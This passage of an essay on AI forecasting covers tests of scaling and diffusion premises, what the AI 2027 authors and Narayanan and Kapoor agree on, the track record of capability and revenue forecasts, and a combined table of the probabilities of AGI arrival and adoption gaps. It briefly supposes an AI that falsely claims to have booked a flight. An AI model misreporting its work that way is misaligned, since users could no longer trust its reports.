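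| 2. Falling loss brings general ability | Progress on kinds of task never trained on | Close to progress on trained tasks | Far behind it | Half as fast, over two generations of models | Unclear; freelance projects hint at transfer |
| 3. No new basic idea needed | Weakest abilities, such as judging research proposals | Rise with each generation | Stay well below experts | Agree with experts as often as people do (77%) by 2029 | Best model 60%, newer ones near chance |
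| 4. Needed scale within years | Operations in the largest training run at the end of 2028 | About 10^29 | About 10^28 or less | 4 × 10^28 | Largest recorded run 5 × 10^26 |
| 5. Transformation follows quickly | Time from proven ability to routine use, with no legal barrier | Under 3 years | Over 10 years | 5 years in a typical job | Quick for code at AI developers, slow in most offices |
| 5. Transformation follows quickly | Firms run mainly by AI | Common by the early 2030s | Rare | 5% of sales in some industry by 2031 | No direct count; best agent fails most freelance projects |
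| 5. Transformation follows quickly | Growth in American output per hour worked | Far above past rates | Close to past rates | 4% a year for three years | No clear effect of AI |

To test the first premise, a developer would have to keep its methods, data mix and practice tasks fixed, then train models with one, ten and a hundred times the compute. OpenAI's published losses don't provide this test, because its methods improved along with its hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either result, since they think AI's effects will be slow even if models improve fast.

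To test the second premise, a developer could leave an entire kind of work, such as transcribing music, out of training and see whether the next model improves at it anyway. Outsiders can't easily run this test on leading models, because developers keep their training data secret. The Remote Labor Index is the nearest substitute, but outsiders don't know how closely the developers' practice tasks resemble its projects.

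Average scores don't provide the evidence needed for the third premise, because a model can gain ten points overall by getting even better at mathematics while its judgement of research proposals doesn't improve at all. Researchers have to measure the same weak abilities in each generation of models, with people scoring the results where no program can.

The figures for the fourth premise start from Grok 4. By the end of 2028, growth of five times a year would produce a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations, while growth at the pace of chip sales would produce one of about 1.1 × 10^28. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is that no leading company had by then trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but the report gives this extremely wide uncertainty because companies reveal so little about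 their training runs.

To test the fifth premise, researchers could measure how long AI takes to reach routine use in a job. The period would start when AI first matches professionals on realistic cases at a lower price, and end when AI does half of that work. Bookkeeping, translation and advertising copy are good candidates in places where nobody needs a licence to do them, because this removes regulation as an explanation for delay.

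Slow adoption could mean that companies are slow to change, as Amodei thinks, or that the models can't yet do the work, as Patel thinks. Ordinary adoption figures can't separate these explanations. Firms run mainly by AI would help, because a new firm built around AI has no old departments to reorganise and no reluctant staff. If such firms took customers from established ones, that would suggest adoption elsewhere was delayed by companies' slowness to change. If people kept trying to build them and they kept failing at the work itself, missing capability would be the better explanation.

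Productivity is the slowest of these measures but comes closest to what people mean by transformation. It needs several years of data because a single year can mislead. For instance, output per hour can jump in a recession when firms dismiss mostly low-paid workers.

### Embarrassing results and convenient excuses

The strong scaling hypothesis would be hard to defend if models trained with a hundred times today's compute were still near chance at judging research. If AI could do most office work cheaply by 2030 but people were still doing nearly all of it in 2040, that would count heavily against the forecast of fast transformation, but not against the hypothesis itself.

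Several results would be strong evidence against the deployment-gap view. One would be firms handing over half of their unregulated office work to AI within three years of AI being able to do it. Another would be a company with a handful of employees taking over a large part of an industry. Three years of 4% productivity growth, well before 2035 and with no other obvious cause, would also be very hard to reconcile with a transformation that takes decades.

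People can explain away almost any of these unfavorable results. Supporters of scaling can say that the next model will succeed, which is the move Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to. They can also say that unreleased systems already do what public ones can't, or decide after the fact that whatever new method worked was a form of scaling. Some of these claims will be true, but they are excuses if nobody said beforehand which model, at what scale, should be able to do what.

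Defenders of slow diffusion can avoid refutation even more easily. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the core of the thesis is the causal framework, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have", and that anyone who shares the framework subscribes to the thesis. No economic statistic could refute a thesis defined this way, but one could refute the forecast that large effects will take decades, so that forecast is the part worth testing. A defender could also dismiss each new sign of adoption as shallow, first because people are only trying AI, then because they use it only for small tasks, and then because firms haven't reorganised.

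Either side can explain away flat productivity by pointing to the productivity J-curve, so both would have to say how many years of flat figures they would accept before changing their minds.

### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a research centre on technology and security. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also took part, then got Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo to write down what they agreed on. The magazine *Asterisk* published the result on November 12, 2025.

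Much of the agreement depends on the meaning of "strong AGI", which Kapoor and colleagues describe as "humans in the cloud". It means AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top people, but faster and more cheaply. This is a higher standard than human-level general capability, which requires only matching ordinary skilled people. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal.

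The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most work. None of them would be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, or falsely claimed to have booked it, so such a failure in 2029 wouldn't help decide between the two views. The same failure would be more informative later, because the *AI 2027* group thinks developers will plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

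They also thought AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had worked out how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and that governments should watch for an intelligence explosion inside a company. They agreed on policy more easily than one might expect, since people can want outside audits of AI developers no matter when they expect transformative AI to arrive.

The two sides differ most on how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median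 date for strong AGI was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031. Their medians later moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept one clear test. They say their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, by about November 2035. Because the test requires deployment, a system that existed only inside a laboratory might not count, and "no longer useful" is weaker than "wrong". Even so, the test commits them much more firmly than the causal framework alone does.

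Some of the predictions they agreed on already look too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science". AI settled hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, though people usually chose the problems, and it is debatable whether mathematics is a science. They also expected partial automation to speed up AI research, but not dramatically. METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, at least nearly contradicts that. Both sides made these predictions, so getting them wrong doesn't strongly favour either side. But the faster research counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expected outside bottlenecks to hold self-improvement back.

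### Forecasts of capability

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

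Todd's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. He thinks this was partly because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread score charts. If the underlying trend is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks small.

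The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Levent Alpöge used Claude models to settle one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to make real discoveries.

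Forecasts over a single year have been better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The median was too low on the computer-use test OSWorld, at 60% against 72.6%, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, at 88% against a best score of 81%.

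Over longer periods, forecasters have mostly erred by underestimating AI progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a larger tournament, which collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

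The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April 20 to May 11. The panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, and each group's median was between three and three and a half hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's was already near eight hours.

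These misses are a reason to doubt the panel's later dates, but they don't support any particular earlier date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. AGI was defined strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Asking what a panel will agree on also makes the answers harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a critic found an error in how it handled a question framed that way.

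*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates and numbers. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months, so the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting them equally gave a mean of 75%, but nearly half were about compute.

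By October, according to Todd, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. In February the group had found AI's contribution to AI research behind schedule, but in November Mowshowitz judged METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. The group chose the measures and graded its own scenario, but it would have had difficulty giving such high marks to one that was mostly fantasy. The scenario's boldest predictions are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and they can't be tested yet.

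### Forecasts of economic effect

People underestimated AI companies' revenue even more consistently than benchmark scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. In the survey for 2025, forecasters predicted about half of the leading companies' actual total revenue. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be an overcorrection. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

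Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and so far they have been right. This was an easy prediction, because it amounted to saying that the next year and a half would resemble the last. But if someone in early 2025 had known only how good the models would become, they would probably have expected more economic change than there was. That is modest evidence for a longer gap, since 18 months is little time for effects to appear.

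Social effects have been harder to predict than technical ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 forecasters overestimated public attention to AI. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a detailed story of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call it eerily accurate about the technology but say, as Kokotajlo conceded, that it got even the general direction of the social effects wrong. They add that few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, and that the wave of AI election manipulation many had predicted didn't come. A good record of predicting benchmark results therefore doesn't justify equal trust in someone's predictions about jobs or growth.

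The expert panel also forecast AI's importance in 2040, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with technologies of the century such as electricity, a 24% chance that it would rank with those of the millennium such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The last two categories, which total 35%, roughly match Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Experts may think AI can be transformative without being fully general. The mismatch may also come from comparing averages with medians, or experts may not have checked their answers for consistency.

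Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts' average rating on Silver's ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given that technical progress over those nine months was unexpectedly fast. Most panel members evidently don't think better models will bring economic effects much sooner.

### Combining two probabilities

A forecast of transformation needs probabilities for both when AI will be able to do the work and how long people will take to use it. Few people publish both, but Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, does in *My AI Opinions* (2026). His forecasts assume no nuclear war or international pause on AI research. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines the diffusion gap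 as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten.

Alexander based his estimate of a ten-year gap on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halved that because AI has spread faster so far. The gap could be shorter if AI plans its own introduction and does the work of the IT department and trainers a firm would otherwise have to hire. Regulation is the main reason it could be longer. He also thinks AI will probably surpass the top human geniuses in most fields before human-level AI has finished spreading, so he expects both fairly early capability and a long gap.

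If the two are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chances below. Each cell also shows the latest year in which AI would be doing half of knowledge work.

| AGI arrives | Gap under 3 years (25%) | Gap of 3 to 10 years (25%) | Gap over 10 years (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 (25%) | 6.25%, by 2030 | 6.25%, by 2037 | 12.5%, no limit |
| 2028 to 2034 (25%) | 6.25%, by 2037 | 6.25%, by 2044 | 12.5%, no limit |
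| 2035 to 2045 (25%) | 6.25%, by 2048 | 6.25%, by 2055 | 12.5%, no limit |
| After 2045 or never (25%) | 6.25%, no limit | 6.25%, no limit | 12.5%, no limit |

A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 guarantees only about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. The chance is at least 19% by 2037 and at least 25% by 2044. It could be higher, because AGI could arrive early in its period and the gap could be near the short end of its range. For 2044, the highest chance compatible with the table is about 63%. Adding the median AGI date, 2034, to the median gap, ten years, gives 2044, but that doesn't establish a 50% chance by then.

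Independence is a strong assumption. If recursive self-improvement brings AGI early, the same process might soon produce systems that are very good at getting themselves adopted, so early arrival and a short gap would go together. In the extreme case, where the earliest arrivals always have the shortest gaps, the chance by 2030 is at least 25% instead of 6%, and the chance by 2044 is at least 50%. Early arrival could also mean a longer gap, because firms and regulators would be unprepared for AGI in 2027, whereas by 2045 offices would have spent 20 years reorganising around weaker systems.

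Better evidence about capability can change the combined forecast only by a limited amount. If someone accepted Alexander's figures for the gap and then learned for certain that AGI would arrive by 2034, the minimum chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2037 would rise from 19% to 38%. If they instead learned that the gap would be under three years, but remained as uncertain as before about when AGI would arrive, the minimum chance would rise to 50%.
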